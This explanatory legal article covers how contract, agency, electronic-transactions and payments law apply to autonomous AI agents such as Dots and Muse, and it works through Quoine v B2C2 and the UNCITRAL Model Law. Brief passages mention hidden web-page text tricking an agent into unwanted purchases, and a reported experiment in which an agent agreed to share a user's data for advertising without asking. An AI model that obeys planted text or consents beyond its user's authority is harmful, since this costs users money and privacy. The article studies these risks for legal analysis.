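# How existing law applies to autonomous AI agents

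## What is an AI agent in the eyes of the law?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps and take actions with an outside effect, such as buying a product, placing a phone call or publishing a post. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes a process in which an open-ended instruction sets a goal, a plan breaks the goal into steps, and calls to other tools or systems carry out the steps. A chatbot can draft a letter of complaint for a person to send or discard, while an agent can also send it. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, points out that once software can act in this way, disputes about AI extend beyond content to conduct, which is governed by the law of contract, computer access and tort (civil wrongs). Few US statutes or court decisions mention AI agents, and most of the law that applies to them is older and was written for people,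 companies and simpler machines.

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), describes how it ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Current products do more and run for longer. OpenAI's Dots, which reached its $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, each have a cloud computer and keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 after the user buys it. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can also fill in saved passwords and, in the United States, pay at a checkout, though the user still approves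 every purchase.

Meta's rival product, Muse, fills in forms, negotiates for its user and pays with a single-use card number, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Since November 2026 it has also phoned restaurants, insurers and other US businesses for paying subscribers (Keverenge, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, 2026). Businesses run agents too. OpenAI sells one kind, called Presence, and uses it on its own English-language support line, where the company says it resolves 75% of incoming calls without a human (Help Net Security, *OpenAI Presence connects AI agents to enterprise data with built-in guardrails*, 2026).

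Muse, like Dots, waits for the user's approval before making a purchase. Other agents act on their own once configured, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz consider this difference very important for questions of authority and liability. A purchase that a person has reviewed and approved resembles any other online purchase. The harder cases involve steps that nobody reviewed, and even an agent that seeks approval for purchases takes many such steps before checkout.

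### No legal personality

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, because the law grants them that status. In 1819 the US Supreme Court described the corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that AI is not a legal person but property under current law, so it has no rights or duties and therefore cannot be directly liable.

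An AI agent cannot own the goods it orders or owe money for them. Nobody can sue it, fine it or send it to prison. Every legal rule about its conduct must therefore apply to someone else, usually one or more of four parties: the developer, which builds the AI model or the agent product; the deployer, a business that uses an agent in its own dealings; the user, who gives the agent a task; and the platform, the website or service on which the agent acts.

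Some US states, including Idaho and Utah, deny AI legal personhood by statute. Idaho's 2022 ban also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but doesn't affect the status of existing companies (*Idaho Legislation*). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities, including courts and the legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, along with bodies of water, weather and plants. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reads both statutes as reactions to campaigns for the personhood of nature, animals and sentient AI. On that reading, they had little to do with concerns about who pays for a mistaken purchase. In other states, AI lacks personhood by default because no state has passed an equivalent of the incorporation statutes that exist for companies. Some scholars propose a limited form of personhood for AI.

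An AI agent can do things that would be a civil or criminal wrong if a person did them. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) calls AI agents de facto subjects of law because their behaviour either complies with the law or breaks it, whatever their legal status. When an agent's behaviour breaks the law, someone has to determine who is legally responsible.

### Three meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and whose acts can bind the principal. A manager who orders stock for a shop is the owner's legal agent, so the owner owes the price. The standard US account of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Kolt quotes its definition, under which the principal agrees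 that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The legal agent also owes the principal a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the principal's best interests.

A legal agent's power to bind the principal depends on authority. Actual authority is what the principal has expressly or impliedly allowed. Apparent authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act, even if the principal has privately forbidden it.

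An AI agent is not a legal agent, because it is not a person. The *Restatement* says in a comment that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, when a shop owner's software orders stock, the owner has placed the order, just as if they had used a telephone.

Some scholars dispute this. Kolt observes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances, and that the *Restatement* cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already deals with intelligent agents who use discretion and sometimes disobey, a description that fits an AI agent far better than a telephone. Anthony Bellia took the opposite view in 2001, arguing that the relationship between a person and a bot would be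 unrecognisable as one of principal and agent.

Whether an AI agent is classed as a legal agent or a tool affects how much its user is liable for. A principal is generally not liable for what a legal agent does beyond both actual and apparent authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so if the AI agent is a tool, its user remains responsible for its unexpected acts. Simon Chesterman objects to the agency approach because, in the difficult cases where an AI system acts outside its user's control, agency law presumes that the agent is responsible, which would leave no one responsible when the agent is software. That is a strong reason to keep the *Restatement*'s classification. Courts can still borrow agency concepts by analogy, and Baker McKenzie expects the concepts of actual and apparent authority to focus attention on the permissions and passwords a company gave its AI agent and on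 how the company presented the agent to outsiders.

US electronic-transactions statutes use the term "electronic agent". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines it as a computer program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to electronic records, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual at the time". This definition covered simple ordering scripts in 2000, and it also covers Muse. The label gives software no legal standing. Its legal effect comes from another clause, under which a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent took part in making it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

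Attribution is the legal step that treats what a program did as the act of a particular person or company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides it into questions to answer for each act: which legal person the AI agent is acting for, whether that person has authority for the act and has validly delegated it, whether that person has the legal capacity to act, and what rights and obligations follow. The answers may be obvious with one user and one program, but they are less obvious when one AI agent hands part of a task to another, or when the developer has an interest of its own. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The law professor Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law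 has no category for them.

### Where the rules come from

Some of the rules that apply to AI agents are statutes, which legislatures pass. Two US federal examples are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts automated and artificial-voice calls. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a government agency issues under powers a statute gives it. Courts decide what statutes and regulations mean when the parties disagree, so a statute from 1986 can apply to something new in 2026 without any change to its text. In common-law countries, judges also developed much of the law of contract, tort and agency case by case.

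A private contract binds only those who agree to it, but it may be the first rule an AI agent encounters. Platforms require users to accept a contract, their terms of service. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Resy set this policy itself and can delete an account without going to court. But contracts cannot always override statutory duties or remove the basic duties that tort law imposes towards people outside the contract, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz note.

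### How an older rule reaches an AI agent, or misses it

Many legal rules apply to a person's actions, whatever tool that person uses. For example, a person can make an offer by letter, by fax or through a website. If an AI agent counts as another tool, these rules need no amendment, and the dispute is over which person the agent's actions should be attributed to.

Other rules apply to an activity, whoever performs it. Licensing laws often work this way, because a state that restricts the practice of a profession is concerned with the service the customer receives. An official applying such a law can first establish what happened and then determine which person or company was responsible.

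A third group of rules applies to a device or a signal. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts certain calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Those words describe what is heard on the call, so a court can apply them without first deciding how independent the software was. Vehicle safety standards likewise apply to the vehicle.

The failures come from unstated assumptions behind the rules, including that a human performs the act. US copyright generally requires a human author and a US patent requires a human inventor. Baker McKenzie warn that code an AI agent writes from a brief prompt may therefore have no copyright protection. Legislators who anticipate this problem can word statutes to avoid it. California's and New York's recent statutes on the most advanced AI models, for example, refer to conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft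 if a human had committed it. Kolt cites this wording as an instance of AI behaviour matching the description of a crime.

Some offences and securities claims also assume a mind behind the act, because they require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. An AI agent may send an investor a false statement that no person knew existed. Many other rules don't require scienter. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, and strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. The Regulatory Review describes tort law as traditionally requiring a clear causal link between human intent and harm. This overstates the obstacle, because a careless defendant can be liable in negligence without having intended anything.

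Rules can also assume a human reader. Consumer law relies heavily on disclosure, on the theory that a buyer who sees the price, the risks and the cancellation terms can make an informed choice. Christoph Busch, writing about European Union law, argues that this theory fails when an AI agent makes the purchase, because a shop may display every required notice on a page that no human opens. Busch adds that instructions hidden in a web page's text can trick an AI agent into buying something its user did not want, a danger that human shoppers do not face.

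### An example: the repair errand

Suppose a user's dishwasher breaks down. The user tells an AI agent to find a repairer and buy the replacement part for under $200, and has set the agent to act without asking for approval at each step. The agent phones several repair firms and books one. It then opens an account with an online parts shop, accepts the shop's terms of service, orders the part and pays with the user's card. After the repair, it posts a review of the firm under the user's name.

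The user is the obvious candidate for principal, but other parties are involved. A developer built the agent. The parts shop and the review site are platforms, each with its own terms. If one of the repair firms answers its phone with an AI agent, that firm is a deployer, and two programs are arranging an appointment between two legal persons with no human on the call.

| Step in the errand | Law it touches |
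|---|---|
| The user gives the instruction and the $200 limit | Agency principles and attribution: what the user authorised |
| The agent phones repair firms | The TCPA and the regulations under it; state laws on recording calls |
| It opens an account with the parts shop | The CFAA and state computer-access laws; the shop's rules on automated use |
| It accepts the terms of service | Contract law and the electronic-transactions statutes |
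| It chooses and orders the part | Contract law; consumer protection law on prices, descriptions and disclosures |
| It pays with the user's card | Payments law on authorised and unauthorised transactions; the card issuer's contract |
| It posts a review | Consumer protection rules on reviews and endorsements; defamation; the review site's terms |
| The part is the wrong one and floods the kitchen | Negligence and product liability |

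## Is a contract made by an AI agent binding, and on whom?

In the United States, a contract that an AI agent makes is generally binding on the person who used the agent, even if that person never saw the order. The main statute behind this rule is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that each state can choose to enact. Every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer.

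UETA removes obstacles to electronic contracts and leaves most other questions to ordinary contract law. Its preface describes it as "NOT a general contracting statute". It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. A court deciding a dispute about an AI agent's purchase will therefore soon turn from the statute to older rules on authority, mistake and assent.

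### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, step by step

Section 2 defines an electronic agent in almost the same words as the federal E-SIGN Act, so an AI agent that orders goods unsupervised fits the definition. It also defines an automated transaction as one where, on at least one side, no individual reviews the acts or records in the ordinary course. In one of the drafters' examples, a customer orders books from a website that takes and confirms the order by machine. In another, a carmaker's computer orders supplies from a supplier's computer, with no human on either side.

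The drafters had simple programs in mind. They called an electronic agent a tool, and reasoned that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. But they also wrote that, within the useful life of the Act, AI might produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", which learn from experience and modify their own instructions. Courts could then construe the definition of an electronic agent "accordingly". Proskauer suggests that this comment leaves room for some of an agent's actions to count one day as the result of its own intent. Treating them that way would undermine the drafters' reason for holding the user responsible. The comment only concerns which programs count as electronic agents, though, so a court that used it to include learning programs would be confirming that those programs can make contracts for their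 users.

Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". This wording is almost circular, but the drafters' comment explains that the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's own. An order is therefore attributed to "the person operating or programing the machine", not to the machine. A seller can prove whose order it was in any manner, for example by showing that a password or encryption key worked. The buyer can respond with evidence of forgery or hacking. Even if the seller proves whose order it was, its legal effect depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law.

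The phrase "operating or programing" is clear enough when one company does both, like the carmaker. With a consumer product such as Muse, the user operates the agent but the developer programmed it. The user is the better candidate for buyer, since they wanted the goods and the order is in their name. It is also unclear how section 9 applies when a program exceeds the limits its owner set. The drafters illustrated the section with a computer that reorders stock when inventory data falls "within particular parameters", but gave no example of a program that goes beyond them.

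Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and an electronic agent and an individual can also form one. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* and the Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction* closely follow the model text. The drafters wanted to defeat the argument that there is no contract because no human intended one at that moment. A court must still find an offer and an acceptance before it treats an exchange between two programs as a contract, and ordinary contract law determines the terms.

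### Federal law and New York

E-SIGN's clause on contracts made by electronic agents, 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), protects a contract only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person bound. Congress did not define that phrase. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, notes that the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left attribution to existing common-law principles. States that have enacted UETA can generally apply it in place of the federal provisions.

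New York has its own Electronic Signatures and Records Act, which neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them. Proskauer thinks a New York court might apply E-SIGN's clause on electronic agents or look to UETA for guidance. A New York appellate court has held that E-SIGN's equal treatment of paper and electronic contracts is part of state law. An AI agent's purchase is therefore likely to bind its user in New York too, but the state has no equivalent of UETA's section on errors.

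### Which errors section 10 covers

Section 10 covers changes and errors that occur when one party transmits an electronic record to the other. Paragraph 1 applies if the parties had agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one party followed it, and the procedure would have caught the error, that party can avoid the effect of the faulty record.

Paragraph 2 protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", such as a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a retailer's website. The shopper can undo the order if the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must also notify the retailer promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule does not apply if the website shows a confirmation screen. Paragraph 3 leaves all other cases to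 the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake.

Some commentators extend paragraph 2 to errors by the individual's own agent. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* says that a customer whose shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one can reverse the purchase if the agent provided no means to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* advises companies that provide shopping agents to add confirmation steps, because users might otherwise be able to reverse the transactions.

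The statute's text does not support this reading. Paragraph 2 requires that an individual make the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. In the mug example, the customer's own program made the error. The drafters' comment says that the paragraph "applies only to errors made by individuals" and calls a mistake by an electronic agent a system error, which falls under paragraph 1 or the law of mistake.

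A user who writes a careless prompt could argue that an agent running on OpenAI's or Meta's servers is the electronic agent of "another person", the developer, and that the prompt was an error in dealing with it. But paragraph 2 requires the individual to notify the person who received the mistaken record and to return the goods to that person. These conditions fit a seller with its own ordering system much better than a developer that never had the goods. They would also fit a retailer's own shopping assistant, because the retailer is the seller.

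According to TinyFish, a working group sent the UETA drafters a preliminary memorandum in 1999 that proposed broader defences than those in the final Act. It would have treated an agent's operations as the user's acts, with exceptions for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". TinyFish does not say who wrote the memorandum or how the drafters responded. The final Act has no such list, and an agent's unpredictability is not a defence in itself. However, the Act's comments allow a person to challenge attribution with evidence of forgery or hacking, and section 10 leaves many malfunctions to the law of mistake.

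### An order for 100 parts instead of 10

Suppose a landlord needs 10 dishwasher door seals at $15 each, but the parts shop receives an order for 100. The landlord expected to pay $150 but is billed $1,500. The law that applies depends on how the error happened.

| How 10 became 100 | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord types 100 into the shop's own ordering assistant, which offers no chance to correct it | UETA section 10, paragraph 2 | The landlord can undo the order by giving prompt notice and returning the unused seals |
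| The landlord's agent sends an order for 10, but it arrives as 100 after the shop skips an agreed check that would have caught the change | UETA section 10, paragraph 1 | The landlord can avoid the order if the landlord's side carried out the check |
| The landlord's agent misreads the task and orders 100 | Law of mistake | The order stands unless the landlord meets the test for a one-sided mistake |
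| The shop hides text on its page that tricks the agent into ordering 100 | Law of fraud | The landlord has a strong case for cancelling |

The most typical error by an AI agent is misreading its task. Stern and Greenwood apply a test for a mistake by one party to shopping agents, taken from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material adverse effect on the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. Also, either the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake, or the mistake must make enforcement unconscionable (grossly unfair).

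The landlord would find the last two requirements the hardest to meet. A parts shop that regularly sells seals by the hundred has no reason to question the order, unless the agent added a delivery note saying that the seals were for 10 dishwashers. Stern and Greenwood give a similar example, in which an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, and leaves a note about a conference in Paris, Texas. On risk, the shop could argue that people who let an AI agent order unsupervised know that it may get a number wrong. This argument seems reasonable when the landlord could have set a spending limit and the shop had no way to check.

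If the order stands, the landlord may try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims arising from using them. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms. A refund from the landlord's bank is a separate matter under payments law.

### Authority and ratification

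The result could be different if the landlord had sent a human assistant to buy the seals. The assistant would have had actual authority to order only 10. The landlord would owe the price of 100 only if the landlord's own words or conduct, which might include paying for earlier bulk orders, had led the shop to reasonably believe that the assistant could order that many. If the assistant had neither actual nor apparent authority, the shop's claim would be against the assistant, whereas with an AI agent the shop would have nobody but the landlord to pursue.

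If the AI agent is a tool, the landlord starts out responsible for the whole order and must rely on the doctrine of mistake to escape it. In many purchases the two approaches would lead to the same result, because the shop sees a valid login, a working card and the right delivery address. The result would also be the same if the agent had sent the shop a message stating a $200 limit, because the shop could not reasonably believe that a $1,500 order was authorised and would have reason to know of a mistake.

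Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* reported in October 2025 that US courts had yet to apply common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises retailers that, under English law, sales by AI agents will have to rely on agency principles and will bind the customer only if the agent acts within its actual or apparent authority. Scholars disagree. According to TinyFish, Ayres and Balkin argue that someone who uses an AI agent to make contracts cannot escape them by pleading ignorance of what it did, because contract law judges people by their outward conduct and not their private intentions. Others would instead use tort law to handle agreements that no human reviewed.

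Better software could prevent some of these disputes. Desai (2026) argues that modern software engineering, particularly the separation between a user's program and the server it contacts, can control an AI agent arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. For instance, a server that rejects any payment above $200 would have stopped the order for 100 seals, but not an order for 13. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

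A person can also become bound later by ratification, which means accepting an act that was unauthorised when it took place. If the landlord discovers the error, installs 10 seals and keeps the other 90 to sell, a court could readily find ratification. Stern and Greenwood add that a customer who has the chance to correct an order but does not do so has arguably adopted it as final. But ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, and an order confirmation that the agent opened and filed without telling the landlord is weak evidence of that knowledge. Section 15 of UETA treats an electronic record as received even if no individual is aware of it, but receiving a record does not amount to approving what it describes.

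### Terms that only the agent saw

When the agent opens an account with the parts shop, it may click a button accepting several pages of terms that the user never sees. Courts generally enforce online terms if the customer had reasonable notice of them and did something that showed assent. It is unclear how an AI agent's click fits this test. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* (2026) explains that the doctrine developed around recognisable human acts such as browsing, reviewing and clicking, and that an agent spreads these acts across different times and interfaces.

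The shop has the stronger argument for ordinary terms. Section 14 allows a contract to form even if no individual reviewed the "resulting terms and agreements". Courts also routinely hold people to terms they had the chance to read but ignored. If a user asks an agent to buy something online, the request reasonably includes accepting the seller's usual conditions on delivery, returns and payment. Otherwise, users could avoid those conditions just by having an agent click for them.

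This reasoning is weaker for terms unrelated to the task. TinyFish describes an experiment, accepted for the CHI 2026 conference, in which an AI agent had to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. After concluding that it was a required step, the agent also consented to share the user's data for personalised advertising, without asking the user. The user had authorised only the subscription. If a real company relied on such a click, the user could argue that the agent had no authority to agree and that the user had no notice. According to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, it is also unclear whether a retailer can meet a duty to inform a consumer about cancellation rights by showing them to an AI agent.

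UETA has one firm rule that may help the user. Under section 8, an electronic record is unenforceable against its recipient if the sender prevents the recipient from storing or printing it. A shop that wants to hold customers to terms that only their agents saw should therefore let the agents save a copy. If those terms ban AI agents, the shop may also object to the agents accessing its website.

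### *Quoine v B2C2*: two programs and an abnormal price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is one of the most detailed on contracts made by programs on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update its own trading program, which then lost access to prices from other exchanges. This left few orders on Quoine's exchange. The exchange's software flagged two customers trading with borrowed cryptocurrency as possibly unable to repay, and closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available.

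The only remaining sell price was a fallback in software run by B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the software to use 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data, so that it could keep running. On April 19, 2017, the two sides' programs made 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate of around 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

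The court held that the contracts were valid even though neither side knew about them when they formed. It drew on a 2007 English case in which insurers were bound by policies that software had issued without their knowledge, using criteria they had set for accepting customers. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the other traders had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known of it or should have. To rule on this defence, the court had to decide what it means for a party to know something when its program makes the contract.

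Four of the five judges asked whether Boonen, the programmer, had set the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and had done so to take advantage of the mistake. (A person has constructive knowledge of what a reasonable person in the same position would have known.) They considered knowledge gained at any time from the programming until the contract formed, so a person who learned of a mistake after writing the program and left it running to exploit the mistake could also lose. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions and had not foreseen the events that led to the trades. The majority also held that the other traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

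The majority's test relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. A court could therefore trace a trade back to the programmer's choices. This is much harder with an AI agent, because the developer's staff may never have considered the kind of purchase it makes. But the judges also referred to the knowledge of the person running the program. If a user told an AI agent to search for obvious pricing errors and buy as much as possible, the instruction would be evidence that the user meant to exploit other people's mistakes.

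### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which expressly covers non-deterministic systems. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Its text and official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) treat automated systems as tools without legal personality, as UETA does. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed the actions that formed it.

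Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. The guide lists factors that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It also assumes that people will often use systems operated by a third party, so the Model Law fits current AI products better than UETA does. In the dishwasher example, the order would be attributed to the landlord even though the agent ran on a developer's servers. The landlord could still bring a claim against the developer under other law.

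An unexpected outcome does not prevent attribution under article 7, but it may matter under article 8, which countries can leave out. Article 8 stops the other party from relying on an automated action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it. The landlord might meet the first condition, but would still have to show that an order for 100 seals should have made the shop suspicious.

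Article 8 is based on the parties' reasonable expectations, not on what a programmer foresaw, so a court can apply it to an AI agent without reconstructing how the agent was built. It is uncertain how article 8 would apply to the facts of *Quoine*. A price 250 times the market rate is strong evidence that the buyers did not expect it, but the parties' own agreement overrides article 8, and Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible. Article 8 is optional because some delegates who negotiated the Model Law thought that existing rules on mistake were sufficient and that a separate provision might interfere with them.

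Businesses can also deal with these issues in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a draft from a European Law Institute project, provides standard terms for this purpose. The institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft when it was published.

### The American Arbitration Association's warning

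The American Arbitration Association, a private provider of dispute resolution, takes a more pessimistic view of existing law. In April 2026 it published *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. According to the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, McCormack and Hoffman expect courts to resolve disputes with doctrines that were not designed for autonomous agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. They doubt that the market will solve the problem by itself, and want the companies building AI agents to develop shared legal infrastructure before courts impose rules case by case.

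Vaughn (2026), in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, reports that the paper also covers ratification, which could bind companies to deals outside the limits they set for their agents. Another concern is class actions, since one software flaw could cause the same mistaken purchase for a great many customers. The association has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells arbitration and already offers an AI arbitrator.

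UETA leaves less doubt than these warnings might suggest about whether an AI agent can make a contract. The paper's concern about evidence is more persuasive. To prove a mistake, the landlord must show that the instruction was for 10 seals and that the agent changed the number. The shop's records will contain only an order for 100, so the landlord may need the developer's logs to prove it.

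## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment its user did not want?

Contract law determines what the buyer owes the seller, while payments law determines whether a bank can leave a charge on its customer's account. The latter depends largely on whether the customer authorised the payment. A buyer with a good claim to cancel a purchase may therefore have no claim against the bank. For example, the right to undo some errors under section 10 of UETA is a right against the seller.

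Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a dishwasher for no more than $500 and later finds a payment of $900. The agent may have misread the instruction, a malicious web page may have manipulated the agent, or a thief may have taken over the user's account. The user's chances of a refund depend on which of these happened and on whether the money came from a bank account or a credit card.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

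In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing regulation, Regulation E, govern most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Businesses have less protection. Their payment orders, and all wire transfers, fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a bank can generally hold a business to a payment the business never authorised if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

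The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of Regulation E, defines an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) describes three tiers of liability when a card or code is lost or stolen. The limit is $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and $500 if the consumer takes longer. If the consumer has still not reported the problem 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer, liability is unlimited for transfers made after that point and before the consumer reports it. To hold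 the consumer liable for more than $50, the bank must show that earlier notice would have prevented the later transfers.

The limits work as follows if the user learns on a Monday that a thief has stolen their debit card details:

| When the thief spends $900 | When the user tells the bank | The most the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Wednesday | $50 |
| Tuesday | Friday | $50, because the payment fell within the first two business days |
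| Thursday | Friday | $500 |
| More than 60 days after a statement showing an earlier theft | The next day | The full $900, plus anything owed for the earlier theft |

A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. As Benton notes, a bank cannot make customers bear more of the loss because they wrote their PIN on the card. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also typically promise consumers zero liability for unauthorised debit card payments, with some exceptions.

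Regulation E's protections for unauthorised transfers do not cover transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. This exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. The commentary applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority. If a consumer lends a debit card to a cousin to buy a $500 dishwasher and the cousin spends $900, the consumer is liable for the full $900.

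### Is an AI agent a "person" with a borrowed card?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so the exclusion does not seem to apply to it. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a "person other than the consumer" to initiate the payment. If the agent is just a tool, the user initiated the payment, so the transfer was not unauthorised.

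The user could instead argue that the developer initiated the payment. As a company, the developer counts as a person, but the user furnished it with an access device by saving a debit card in its product, so the exclusion applies. A court might also treat the AI agent like the cousin, with the same result. When an agent simply misreads its instruction, the user loses under all of these readings.

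The reading matters more for future payments. If the developer counts as the person with the card, the user can make the bank responsible for later payments by telling it that the developer's payments are no longer authorised. If the agent is only a tool, the bank could argue that there is no other person whose authority the user can withdraw. Treating the developer as the person with the card fits the text and preserves this protection.

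Commentators disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin considers the law on disputes between users and their banks largely settled, with the user responsible for what a third party, human or AI, does with their credentials. FBT Gibbons sees a gap in Regulation E and gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Lande (2026), a lawyer writing for banks, warns that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under the regulation. A white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, says it is uncertain how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to agents. Goodwin's reading is the most convincing when the agent simply makes a mistake, but the law is much less clear when an outsider has interfered with the agent.

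The CFPB had issued no rule or guidance on AI agents by November 2026, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants. Under existing guidance, however, the CFPB treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it holds no accounts. A developer that issued its own payment cards could therefore owe its users the same duties as a bank.

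### Credit cards

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, however late the cardholder reports it. But it is harder for a cardholder to show that a payment was unauthorised under Regulation Z than under Regulation E, because Regulation E recognises only actual authority, while Regulation Z also recognises implied and apparent authority. Goodwin thinks a payment by an agent that exceeds its instructions is arguably authorised under Regulation Z.

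A credit card holder can also try to recover the money by disputing a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. According to Chargeflow, the cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to dispute it, and the card issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. If the issuer upholds the dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin warns merchants that users who merely dislike what their agent chose will be tempted to claim that they did not accept the goods or that the seller did not deliver them as agreed.

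### One $900 purchase, three causes

If the agent misread the instruction, a user who paid by debit card probably has no right to a refund from the bank. They would have to rely on the shop's returns policy, the law of mistake or a claim against the developer. A user who paid by credit card could refuse delivery and dispute the charge by arguing that they never accepted the goods. That argument would be much weaker if they had, for example, installed a dishwasher before complaining about it.

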